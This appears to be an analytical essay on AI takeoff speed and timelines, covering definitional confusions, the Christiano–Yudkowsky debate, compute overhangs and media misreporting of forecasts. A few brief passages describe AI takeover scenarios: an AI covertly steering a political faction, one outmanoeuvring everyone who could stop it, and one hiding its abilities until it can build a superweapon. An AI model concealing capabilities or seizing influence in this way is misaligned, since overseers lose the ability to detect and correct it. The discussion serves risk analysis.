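The median takeoff is about three years on the first measure and somewhere between three and ten on the second. Davidson warned that his numbers were still changing and not robust, but both columns reflect the same view. They differ because he expected AI to automate its own research before the rest of the economy. His more aggressive guess was that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already do 40% of those in AI R&D and speed that research up by a factor of about 1.8. Counting from 20% of AI R&D therefore includes some earlier, slower years that counting from 20% of the economy leaves out. The R&D measure should also end sooner, but evidently not by enough to make up for its earlier start.

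A change in the forecaster's beliefs can also change these probabilities. Davidson's median guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 calculations. If his median had been about 10^31, he would have given a 40% chance that takeoff across the whole economy would take under one year, a 70% chance that it would take under three, and a 90% chance that it would take under ten. Someone who saw 10%, 25% and 40% given as estimates of the chance of "a takeoff in under a year" could not tell that the first two rest on the same beliefs and the third on different ones.

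The word "timeline" has a similar problem. Zvi notes that people now typically use it for the time until some form of superintelligence. Used this way, a timeline runs to T(B), the date of the end milestone, and so includes the takeoff. Someone who comes to expect a faster takeoff will then report a shorter timeline, even if the date she expects AGI hasn't changed.

Zvi lists other events that people give timelines for, including AI taking over AI research, AI having some effect on the physical world, visible rule by AI, and the death of every human. Another is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. In November 2026, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. When a reader asked what people mean by losing control, someone at OpenAI replied that some people use such phrases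 as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something more like a gradual loss of influence. The two could be many years apart.

Even a careful record of one person's views can combine several milestones. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, lists Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI since 2018. The 2018 entry is a rough guess based on the probability he gave for machines matching human intelligence by 2040. The November 2020 entry comes from a remark about the point of no return. The November 2023 entry is for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and the April 2025 entry is for an "intelligence explosion".

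The AI Futures Project now uses "AGI" to mean AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and it notes that the event in the 2018 question might come earlier. According to the list, Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. Some of that twenty-year change may be due to the switch in milestones, since people could lose the ability to change course before AI surpasses every expert.

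### When an early date makes takeoff fast by definition

Some definitions of takeoff speed depend partly on the date. Under Christiano's test, for example, takeoff is slow if a four-year doubling of world output comes before a one-year doubling. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the start of 2031 and output doubles that year. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would also have to double between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. If growth stayed at 3% in 2027 and 2028, it would have to reach 37% in both 2029 and 2030.

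Weaker AI would have to spread through the economy extremely quickly to produce growth like that. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and output to double soon afterwards, therefore has to predict a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense. She needn't have a view on how long AI will take to get from AGI to superintelligence. If new evidence convinces her that superintelligence will come sooner, a slow takeoff by this definition becomes less likely, even if her estimate of D stays the same.

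The same three-year step from AGI to superintelligence could count as slow if it happened later. If it began in 2045, weaker AI might already have spread widely enough for output to double over four years first. A late date doesn't guarantee this, since AI might have little economic effect until a new method appears, as Byrnes expects.

An early date for superintelligence doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. The argument assumes that superintelligence soon makes output double within a year. If the use of AI lags years behind its abilities, as Davidson weakly expected, then even after superintelligence arrives, output could double over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and the takeoff would count as slow.

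Some forecasters also use output to define the arrival date, which they set at the first year in which world output doubles. In Christiano's scheme, that doubling ends the takeoff, so such a timeline includes the whole takeoff.

Kokotajlo objects to using world output for either quantity. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design new products and build factories, and AI has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces. Taking political power might require much less. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but it could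 still direct a political faction from behind the scenes.

He finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and Kokotajlo thinks others could do little by then to reverse this. World output, as he reads the long-run estimates, was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth only really picked up around 1850, so anyone using it as the signal would have noticed the shift in power about 150 years late. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and it is only one case, but it shows that a large shift in power can come before a large rise in output.

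Kokotajlo thinks people who ask about takeoff speed mostly care about how much warning the world gets and what state it is in during the crucial period. He would ask whether smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, whether people are alert to the risk, and whether several AI projects are near the front. He then describes two cases in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer by this standard.

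In one scenario, companies take years to deploy new AI widely enough to affect growth. Everyone can see how quickly the research is advancing, and smaller failures give plenty of warning. By the time the economy responds, AI is so advanced that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, without a period of 30% growth in between. This counts as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although the world had years of notice.

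In the other case, a government takes over all the major computing centres in its country and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon outmanoeuvres everyone who could have stopped it. Because the AI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This would count as slow under the test, even though the chance to prevent disaster passed almost at once.

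These cases are good reasons not to use economic growth as a proxy for what AI can do or how dangerous it is. They don't show that growth will usually diverge from capability and danger, and Kokotajlo himself thinks they are probably correlated, though not very strongly. His alternative is also hard to use. He would define a slow takeoff by how far his conditions are met, but he admits that this gives no precise test, and it doesn't specify a length of time. The world might be alert to the risks because takeoff had already lasted ten years, or because a frightening accident had happened just before it began. "Slow" would then have yet another meaning, something like "with plenty of warning". World output can at least be measured, so forecasts of it are useful as long as readers know they are forecasts about the economy.

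### How newspapers reported a delay

The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025, and several newspapers reported that the people behind *AI 2027* had postponed their predictions. The following month the project published corrections to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, and identified some of the same errors in the Washington Post. It said that the Guardian, Inc. and the Mirror had implied that its forecasters were confident about 2027. It also said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Mirror and the Washington Post had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a figure from the new model, and had presented the default forecast on the project's website as Kokotajlo's, when it used Lifland's settings.

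The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because that is when the chances first add up to at least half. A journalist who reported the most likely year in one article and the median in a later one would announce a three-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

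Unlike either of these, the date the website displayed for the new model was the result of running it once with each of its many uncertain settings at its median. The project also runs the model many times with randomly drawn settings and takes the median result, which can be a substantially different date.

Kokotajlo had changed his mind, but by less than the coverage suggested. His median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the project assumes when it graphs his forecasts, the change was about two and a half years. Some articles gave the figures 2027 and 2034, which are seven years apart.

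| What changes | From | To | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely year for AGI becomes the median | mid-2027 | mid-2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo revises his median for AGI | mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| AGI becomes superintelligence, and Kokotajlo's forecast becomes the model's result with Lifland's settings | December 2030 | mid-2034 | 3.5 years |

Only about a third of the apparent delay came from a change of mind. Half came from comparing one forecast's date for one milestone with another forecast's date for a different milestone.

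The articles didn't all make this mistake in the same way. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026) uses the same milestone when it compares the two forecasts for coding, which AI automates in 2027 in the old scenario and in the 2030s in the new model. But the article also gives a delay of "about" three years alongside a date of 2034 for superintelligence. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the scenario, so 2034 would be at least six years later. Readers can't tell which milestone the three years refer to.

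The mismatch is worse in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an Inc. article that a blog reposted. The article in effect compares a date for automated coding with a date for superintelligence. It describes *AI 2027* as a prediction that superintelligence would emerge by April 2027 and destroy humanity, and states that Kokotajlo now expects superintelligence in 2034. In the scenario, however, the event nearest to April 2027 is the arrival of the superhuman coder.

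Nine months after the corrections, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2034 that January. Neither date was his median for AGI at the time, and 2034 was the model's date for superintelligence. A reader who took 2034 as the date for AGI and added a two-year takeoff would put superintelligence in 2036, counting the takeoff twice.

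The coverage also left out the changes in takeoff forecasts. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's date, while his median for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything was about a year and a half earlier. The gap between his two dates was therefore about three years shorter than the model's. He thought the model made takeoff too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. He expected a later start and a faster takeoff than the model did, and a headline about a single "delay" can't convey both. The AI Futures Project thinks forecasting takeoff is at least as important as forecasting arrival, although it gets far less attention. The project's corrections were mostly about arrival dates because the articles it was correcting focused on them.

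The newspapers were only partly to blame. The project acknowledged that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 to distinguish their most likely year from their medians, but by then the scenario had been public for more than seven months with a year in its title.

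By the time Voss wrote about a delay, Kokotajlo's forecasts had been getting earlier for months. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected by November that this milestone would arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately made development much slower. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

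Kokotajlo's dates are for different milestones, so they can mislead when listed without them. His forecasts were December 2030 in January, mid-2028 in April, the end of 2028 in August and 2027 in November, which would make him seem slightly more cautious over the summer. The April date is for the coder, and the August date is for the researcher, which is a harder milestone. His date for the coder moved about a year and a half earlier in April, and his date for the researcher moved about a year or more earlier between August and November.

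## The view that a gradual takeoff brings the arrival date forward

Arrival date and takeoff speed are separate quantities, but one may affect the other. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument for a link in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, where he claimed that a more gradual takeoff means faster progress.

His claim was about AI's effects on the world. He thought that people who disagree about takeoff mostly agree about what a superintelligence could do, but disagree about how much AI will change the world before then. Those who expect a sudden takeoff think the earlier systems will matter little compared with superintelligence, while those who expect a gradual one think these systems will already have changed the world radically by the time it arrives. So if two people expect superintelligence in the same year, the one who expects a gradual takeoff must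 expect large changes sooner.

That version takes the date of superintelligence as given. A later, stronger version is that, for any fixed difficulty of building AGI, AGI arrives earlier if takeoff is gradual than if it is sudden.

### How early AI would speed up later AI

In a gradual takeoff, AI becomes useful well before it reaches human level, including for AI research. It also earns money, which pays for more researchers and more computing power. As it takes over other jobs, some of the people who did them can go to work on AI as engineers, supervisors of AI systems or producers of training data. All of this leads to better AI, which is more useful still. In a sudden takeoff, AI isn't worth much until it crosses some threshold, so until then people have to do the research without much help from it.

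AI's direct help with research is the most important part of this argument. Investors may spend heavily on AI because they expect AGI, even if existing systems earn little, so years of heavy spending could also precede a sudden takeoff. And most people who lose an office job can't easily become AI researchers.

Davidson's 2023 model gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. It builds on an earlier forecast by Cotra, which put human-level AI in about 2052 and left out AI's help with AI research. Davidson added that help, along with a "wake-up" after which investors spend far more, and his model gave 2043. Both forecasts are now very old and the two models may differ in other ways, but the feedback seems to have brought the date forward by about nine years.

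### The arithmetic for a fixed difficulty

Let W be the amount of research needed to reach AGI, measured in years of work at the pace people would manage without AI's help. Let m(t) be the actual pace at time t as a multiple of that unaided pace. AGI then arrives at the time T for which

∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt = W

Suppose AGI requires 20 years' worth of research at the pace people would manage without AI. If takeoff is sudden and AI gives no help beforehand, AGI arrives in year 20. Now suppose takeoff is gradual. AI gives no help for five years, doubles the pace for the next five, and then raises it to five times the original pace. The first five years cover 5 years' worth of research and the next five cover 10. The remaining 5 years' worth take one year, so AGI arrives in year 11.

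The equation can also be written as

T = W − ∫₀ᵀ (m(t) − 1) dt

The integral is the extra research that AI adds before AGI arrives, and it brings the arrival date forward by exactly that amount. In the example, AI adds 5 years' worth of research during the second five years and 4 in the final year, for a total of 9.

Help that comes late saves little time, however large it is. If the pace stays at 1 for 19 years and then jumps to 10, AGI arrives in year 19.1 instead of year 20. The timing matters because automating a small share of the work speeds up a project only slightly. If AI does a share p of the research in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − p), which is known as Amdahl's law. AI that does a tenth of the work raises the pace by only 11%. If the help comes from automation alone, AI must do half the work to double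 the pace and four fifths to multiply it by five. The example therefore assumes that AI can do half of AI research after only five years.

The argument also assumes that m never falls below 1. It could, because a gradual takeoff gives governments years of visible change to react to, and they might restrict research. Profits could also draw researchers away from the work AGI needs, if that differs from the work that earns money. If the pace halved after year 5, the remaining 15 years of research would take 30, and AGI would arrive in year 35 instead of year 20. But m would fall below 1 only if the restrictions or distractions outweighed all the help that AI gives, which seems possible but less likely than a net gain.

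If the argument is right, a gradual takeoff gives people less total time to prepare for AGI but more warning that it is coming. In the first example, someone who starts preparing today has 20 years if takeoff is sudden and 11 if it is gradual. Someone who waits until AI is visibly speeding up research has no time if takeoff is sudden and six years if it is gradual.

### When the difficulty is unknown

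The comparison changes if AGI might be much harder to build. Suppose W is 80 and AI's help follows the same gradual path. The first ten years still cover 15 years' worth of research. The remaining 65 years' worth takes 13 years at five times the unaided pace, so AGI arrives in year 23.

| Research needed | AGI arrives if takeoff is sudden | AGI arrives if takeoff is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Year 20 | Year 11 |
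| 80 years | Year 80 | Year 23 |

In both rows, the arrival date is earlier with a gradual takeoff than with a sudden one. But the arrival date for a sudden takeoff in the first row is still three years earlier than the date for a gradual takeoff in the second.

Forecasters don't know which row they are in, and they may have reason to link takeoff speed to difficulty. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two rows are equally likely. She gives sudden takeoff a 90% chance if AGI is easy, because AI would cross the threshold before it became useful for much else, but only a 10% chance if AGI is hard.

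If she then learns that takeoff will be gradual, she should conclude that AGI is probably hard. Her median arrival date is then year 23, compared with year 20 if she learns that takeoff will be sudden. For her, a gradual takeoff is evidence of a later median date, even though it would make AGI arrive earlier at either level of difficulty. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Her average date is still earlier if takeoff is gradual, at about year 22 rather than year 26, because a sudden takeoff leaves a 10% chance of waiting until year 80.

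A forecaster can therefore consistently expect both a late AGI and a gradual takeoff. People with this view usually think that every improvement in AI is hard. If so, abilities build up slowly, which makes the takeoff gradual, and the total work is large, which makes AGI late. AI's help may also grow more slowly than in the table. If W is 80 and the pace is 1 for 20 years, 1.5 for the next 20 and 2 after that, AGI arrives in year 55, which is still late, though 25 years sooner than without AI's help.

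A forecaster can also expect early AGI and a sudden takeoff if she thinks AI needs only modest abilities to set off explosive growth. If W is 8, AGI arrives in year 8 with no help from AI, three years earlier than in the gradual takeoff in the first row of the table. AI crosses the threshold before companies have time to build it into the economy. Neither forecaster contradicts the argument, because neither has to claim that a sudden takeoff would bring AGI sooner at the same level of difficulty.

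### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects a sudden takeoff, criticised Christiano's essay in September 2021. He called it "disingenuous" to say that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from the present, and that those effects are early only relative to when superintelligence becomes possible, a date that depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales. He thought an honest graph would show the slow curve starting to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and peaking later.

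Christiano compares two dates in the same row of the table, while Yudkowsky compares people who believe different rows apply. Yudkowsky is right that "slower takeoff means faster progress" is a misleading description of what the two camps expected. But his objection doesn't refute the fixed-difficulty argument, which isn't about which camp predicted earlier dates.

In the conversation that followed, Christiano defended the mechanism rather than the wording. He expected that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He thought AI would overtake people as the main source of progress when it was about as fast as they were, so he saw no reason to expect it to contribute almost nothing until it could double its abilities in seconds. The exception he made was that a sudden takeoff was very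 likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day began to. In the notation above, m would stay at 1 until then, and AGI would arrive later than it needed to.

Yudkowsky also asked whether the prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that he would have been wrong if this meant a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) and not merely that things felt crazy. His answer supports Yudkowsky's description of the two camps, because Christiano's gradual takeoff did not fit a very early date.

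Their underlying disagreement is about whether AI will help much before the threshold. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), gives several reasons why Yudkowsky expects little change until then. Regulators may keep useful AI off the market for years. An AI that intends to harm people may hide its abilities until it can succeed. And AGI may depend on an insight that earlier systems lack completely, just as no slightly worse nuclear bomb came before the first one that worked.

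Not all of these reasons bear on the arrival date. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road, but AI companies generally don't need permission to use their own coding tools, so AI could speed up research long before it changed the economy. If AIs hid their abilities, researchers might lose some help, though perhaps not for long. In Alexander's example, an AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon, so it hides its abilities for a year. The argument has a much more serious problem if AGI depends on a missing insight, because earlier systems might then do little to bring AGI closer.

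Yudkowsky's main evidence for such an insight is the evolutionary step from apes to humans, which Byrnes relies on too. The earlier step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also brought roughly four times as many neurons, but it had no comparable effect. Alexander makes a comparison he admits is very forced. About 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared separate chimpanzees from humans, and the same fraction of AI's history, from 1955 to 2022, is about a year. On that scale, chimpanzee-level AI would have very little time to speed up research before human-level AI replaced it.

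Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so it left easy improvements unmade. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. Its sales would jump once it set one up, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements as they go.

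This is a good reason to give the chimpanzee analogy little weight, as Alexander ends up doing. But it doesn't show that companies will know which improvements matter. Yudkowsky points to the Wright brothers and other inventors who succeeded with ideas that most funders in their field had overlooked. Christiano wasn't certain either, and gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Shape and length

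The argument depends on the shape of the takeoff, and it fails if "slower" means "longer". Suppose the start milestone is the point at which AI begins to speed up AI research, the end milestone is AGI, and W is again 20. In the gradual cases below, AI begins to speed up research after five years.

| AI's help with research | Length of takeoff | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None before AGI | Almost zero | Year 20 |
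| 5 times the unaided pace from year 5 | 3 years | Year 8 |
| Twice the pace for five years, then 5 times | 6 years | Year 11 |
| 1.5 times the pace from year 5 | 10 years | Year 15 |

The sudden takeoff is the shortest and brings AGI last, which fits the argument. Among the gradual takeoffs the order is reversed, and the longest brings AGI seven years later than the shortest. If AI starts to help on the same date in every case, a longer takeoff must bring AGI later, because the date of AGI is the start date plus the length of the takeoff. The argument is based on comparing a world in which AI helps with one in which it doesn't, so it is no reason to expect a ten-year takeoff to bring AGI sooner than a three-year one.

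It applies even less to a takeoff measured from AGI to superintelligence, which happens after the arrival date. Suppose superintelligence needs another 20 years of research at the unaided rate. If research continues at five times that rate after AGI, this takeoff lasts four years. If research jumps to 100 times that rate as soon as AGI exists, the takeoff lasts about ten weeks, but AGI still arrives in year 11.

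Christiano's own example suggests a takeoff that is gradual and fairly short. If the first doubling of research speed is followed by another after six months, a third after three more, and so on, the intervals add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

At that rate, any number of further doublings would fit into the year after the first. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings, but someone could accept all of Christiano's reasoning about gradual progress and still expect AI to go from doubling the pace of research to superintelligence within a year.

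What is supposed to be gradual also matters. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts small and grows much faster, it hardly affects total output until it is about to overtake the rest. Suppose world output is 100 units, of which AI accounts for 0.02 units. If the AI part grows tenfold every year and the rest grows by 3%, total output is 103 after one year, 108 after two, 129 after three and 313 after four.

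This takeoff is sudden by Christiano's test, because world output more than doubles in the fourth year and hasn't doubled over any four-year period before then. But AI's contribution grows at a constant rate throughout, and AI could be speeding up AI research the whole time. The arrival date depends on that help with research, which may be large long before it shows up in world output.

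## Whether an earlier arrival makes takeoff slower or faster

When AGI arrives may also affect how long takeoff lasts. Some people think an early AGI would take off slowly, because there would be fewer chips to run it on. Others think it would take off fast, because whatever made AI easy to build would also make it easy to improve. This matters to anyone who wants to delay AI, because a delay could add years before takeoff but shorten takeoff itself.

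### OpenAI's preferred combination

OpenAI took the first view in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in February 2023. Altman described four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoffs, where takeoff is the period from the first AGI to more powerful successors. He wrote that many people at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination.

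Long timelines with a slow takeoff would seem safer still, because people would have the same amount of time during takeoff and more time before it. Altman's choice makes sense only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. He thought it would, partly because a larger compute overhang (a stock of chips already available when the right method is found) would build up, and partly because AI developers seemed more likely to coordinate if AGI came soon.

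He also valued the time that a slow takeoff gives people to learn from experience how to make AI safe and adapt to it. But he didn't rely on an early start to keep takeoff slow throughout, because he expected even a transition that started slowly to go quickly in its final stages. He thought AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

### How a compute overhang shortens takeoff

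Suppose AGI needs only one more idea, and the computing power available for AI triples every year. If researchers find the idea five years later, they can run 3^5 = 243 times as many copies of the AI on the first day, for example 2.4 million instead of 10,000.

No overhang builds up if a lack of computing power is what delays AGI. If each copy turns out to need 243 times as many chips as people had hoped, AGI also arrives five years later, but the extra chips only meet the extra need, so the number of copies on the first day stays the same. Byrnes, who thinks an idea is missing, therefore has more reason to worry about an overhang than Erdil, who expects hardware to limit progress.

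*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post about overhangs, assumes that 100 times as many copies of an AI researcher do only 10 times as much research, because clones tend to have the same ideas. Each year of chip growth triples the number of copies, so under this square-root rule it makes research √3, or about 1.7, times as fast.

Suppose a takeoff that started today would last two years. A takeoff that starts s years later needs the same total amount of research but does it at a faster pace, so its length in years, D, satisfies

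3^(D/2) = 1 + 2 / 3^(s/2)

| Delay before takeoff starts | Copies on the first day | Length of takeoff | Superintelligence arrives later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 24 months | – |
| 1 year | 3× | 17 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 9× | 11 months | 11 months |
| 5 years | 243× | under 3 months | 39 months |

Delaying the start of takeoff never makes superintelligence arrive earlier here, because a takeoff that starts later can't overtake one that is already under way. But a two-year delay postpones superintelligence by only 11 months, because it also shortens the takeoff by more than half.

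Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more useful a month is during takeoff than before it. A one-year delay adds 12 months before takeoff and removes seven months from it, so it does harm if a month during takeoff is worth more than about 1.7 months beforehand. For a five-year delay, the threshold is about 2.8 months. The overhang argument is therefore stronger against short delays than long ones, and it doesn't apply to a delay that also stops the stock of chips from growing.

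Slower AI progress would probably also mean fewer chips, because companies buy more when AI becomes more useful. If computing power only doubled each year during a five-year delay, there would be 2^5 = 32 times as many copies on the first day, which is a large overhang but far below 243. A commenter on the forum post argues for hurrying because world spending on AI chips has been doubling every couple of years, so a company that raises its own spending quickly gives the unused stock less time to grow.

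### Coordination and the value of time

Altman's claim about coordination has held up only in part. In 2023 a handful of companies, nearly all Western, led the field, and several of their leaders took the risks seriously. Training also required so much computing power that it was fairly obvious who was doing it. An agreement now would have to cover more parties. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones, or 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods.

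On the other hand, developers have become more willing to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026), neither Altman nor Amodei signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, and both Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, supported him. A few more years brought more competitors, but also evidence that persuaded people who had been unwilling to slow down.

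That history supports the claim that time is worth more once AI is powerful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because that year's models couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared trying to learn about alignment from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Later systems can also do some of the safety research. Governments usually write rules in response to something they can see, so a year with very capable AI in use may produce more regulation than several years before it.

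The main objection to Altman's argument is that companies can't choose the takeoff speed. They can bring AGI forward by working harder, but how long takeoff lasts depends mostly on the technology. If AI turns out to improve itself within months however many chips there are, a company that hurried will have lost years of preparation for almost no benefit.

Another commenter on *An illustrative model* points out that technical constraints set the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls what is happening. Governments or a coalition of companies could hold takeoff far below the fastest possible pace, and a pause might give them time to establish that control. An overhang would then raise the maximum speed of takeoff without necessarily making it faster. It would also make cheating more tempting, because anyone who broke an agreement to go slowly could advance much faster.

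### Two ways to bring AGI forward

The effect of an earlier date also depends on what brings it forward. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, capability is the sum of the logarithms of training spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff starts when this sum reaches a fixed level. If developers reach that level by spending ten times as much, they need only a tenth of the combined efficiency, which leaves AI to make some of the improvements during takeoff that developers would otherwise have made beforehand.

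Reducing one overhang therefore enlarges another. Software matters most because AI can improve it fastest. Building a new supercomputer takes more than a year, but a better algorithm can run on chips that are already installed.

Larger training runs also let developers run more copies of the AI afterward. In the post's simplified version of how training scales, a run that uses 100 times as much compute trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. The company needs a supercomputer 100 times as big to finish in the same time. It can then use that supercomputer to run the trained model, and since each copy needs ten times as much compute, it can run ten times as many copies as before.

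The post then compares a baseline with a case in which developers use up the unspent money three times as quickly before takeoff. The peak rate of progress rises from 24 to 52 factors of ten per year. Without the extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28, so the copies account for most of the effect. These rates are unrealistically high, and the post uses them only to show the direction and relative size of the effect. According to the post, the extra copies may also matter much less than this, because returns to more researchers may fall faster than it assumes and newer techniques need more computing power to run each copy.

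On this account, a company that spends more on training brings AGI forward and makes takeoff faster. A company that instead brings it forward by finding more efficient software makes takeoff slower, because fewer easy improvements remain. But spending more now doesn't change takeoff speed if spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway.

This objection considerably weakens OpenAI's argument. Hurrying shrinks the stock of unused chips, but most companies that hurry both spend more and improve their software, and the extra spending may leave more for AI to improve quickly. The model behind the objection has arbitrary parameters, so we can't use it to determine which effect is larger. But it does show that we can't infer less overhang from an early AGI without knowing which kind of overhang is meant.

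### The case for a faster takeoff

The best-developed case that an early AGI would lead to a fast takeoff comes from the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model. The model simulates one leading AI company from the present to superintelligence. It uses the same equations throughout, but different parts of the process matter in each of three stages.

In the first stage, AI learns to do all of the company's coding. Like the calculation behind *AI 2027*, the model extends METR's trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete to the length an Automated Coder would need to manage. It then adjusts the trend for three factors. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would delay the Automated Coder. AI already helps with research and will probably help more, which would bring the Automated Coder forward. And each doubling in task length may again be easier than the last.

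The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Coding is no longer the obstacle, but the company still has limited computing power for experiments, so it has to choose them well. The forecasters call this skill research taste, which includes setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if the Automated Coder already has good taste, and if AI's taste improves quickly.

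In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. The outcome then depends largely on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations, going from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence takes only months. In others, the acceleration fades, and the company needs more computing power to reach superintelligence.

The ratio b is the length of one doubling of R&D uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up research) divided by the length of the previous doubling, assuming that only better taste helps. If each doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the last, and better taste meanwhile makes research twice as productive, b is 1.4 / 2 = 0.7 and the doublings get shorter. If better taste instead makes research only a sixth more productive, b is 1.4 / (7/6) = 1.2 and they get longer.

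Small differences in b have large effects. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months when b is 0.7 and 13 years when b is 1.2. The project's model for *AI 2027* had a central value of about 0.7, and its newer model has a b of 1.2 in the median case. The 1.2 figure leaves out the growth in computing power and the remaining benefit from automated coding, both of which make takeoff faster.

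The newer model's simulations vary widely around that median. With Lifland's settings, doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. That second share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, so simulations with this sharp acceleration are about 2.6 times as likely as the others to reach one that early.

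The project gives two reasons for this correlation. First, some settings make automation more valuable both before and after the superhuman coder. For example, if computing power for experiments is only a mild bottleneck, AI coders speed up research on the way to full automation and afterwards. Second, the forecasters assumed that research taste tends to improve quickly in simulations where coding ability does.

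The first reason follows from how AI research works in the model, and something like it is very likely true in reality. The second is a judgement that the forecasters put into the model, so the 35% isn't independent evidence for it. The judgement is reasonable because the same advances in training could improve both skills, but coding is much easier to practise and check than choosing a good research direction.

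### Lifland's and Kokotajlo's adjustments

Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo fully accepts the model's results. Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because he thinks the automation of hardware research and the wider economy, which the model leaves out, could matter after a year or so. Companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

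He also put the arrival date later than the model did, because he expected the model to have unknown flaws and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. Unknown flaws could also make takeoff slower, but he thought the reasons for a faster one were stronger. His 30% and 60% estimates are averages over all possible arrival dates. Anyone who accepts the correlation should put the chance of a takeoff of under a year above 30% if the Automated Coder arrives unusually early, and below 30% if it arrives very late.

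Kokotajlo also expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, but he doubts the correlation. Part of him thinks that a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power will be available by then. He also expects that the first methods to succeed will probably use that power wastefully. If a method needs 1,000 times as much computing power as necessary, AI could remove much of the waste soon after takeoff begins, which would let the company run more AI on the same chips.

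This combines the overhang argument with the claim in *An illustrative model* that reaching AGI through more computing power leaves more software improvements still to be made. Kokotajlo presented it only as a doubt he wanted to think about further. The AI Futures Project's model includes growth in computing power, so its simulations must already contain some of this effect. But they may understate it if a missing idea delays AI progress for years while companies continue to build data centres.

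### What an early arrival would cause and what it would reveal

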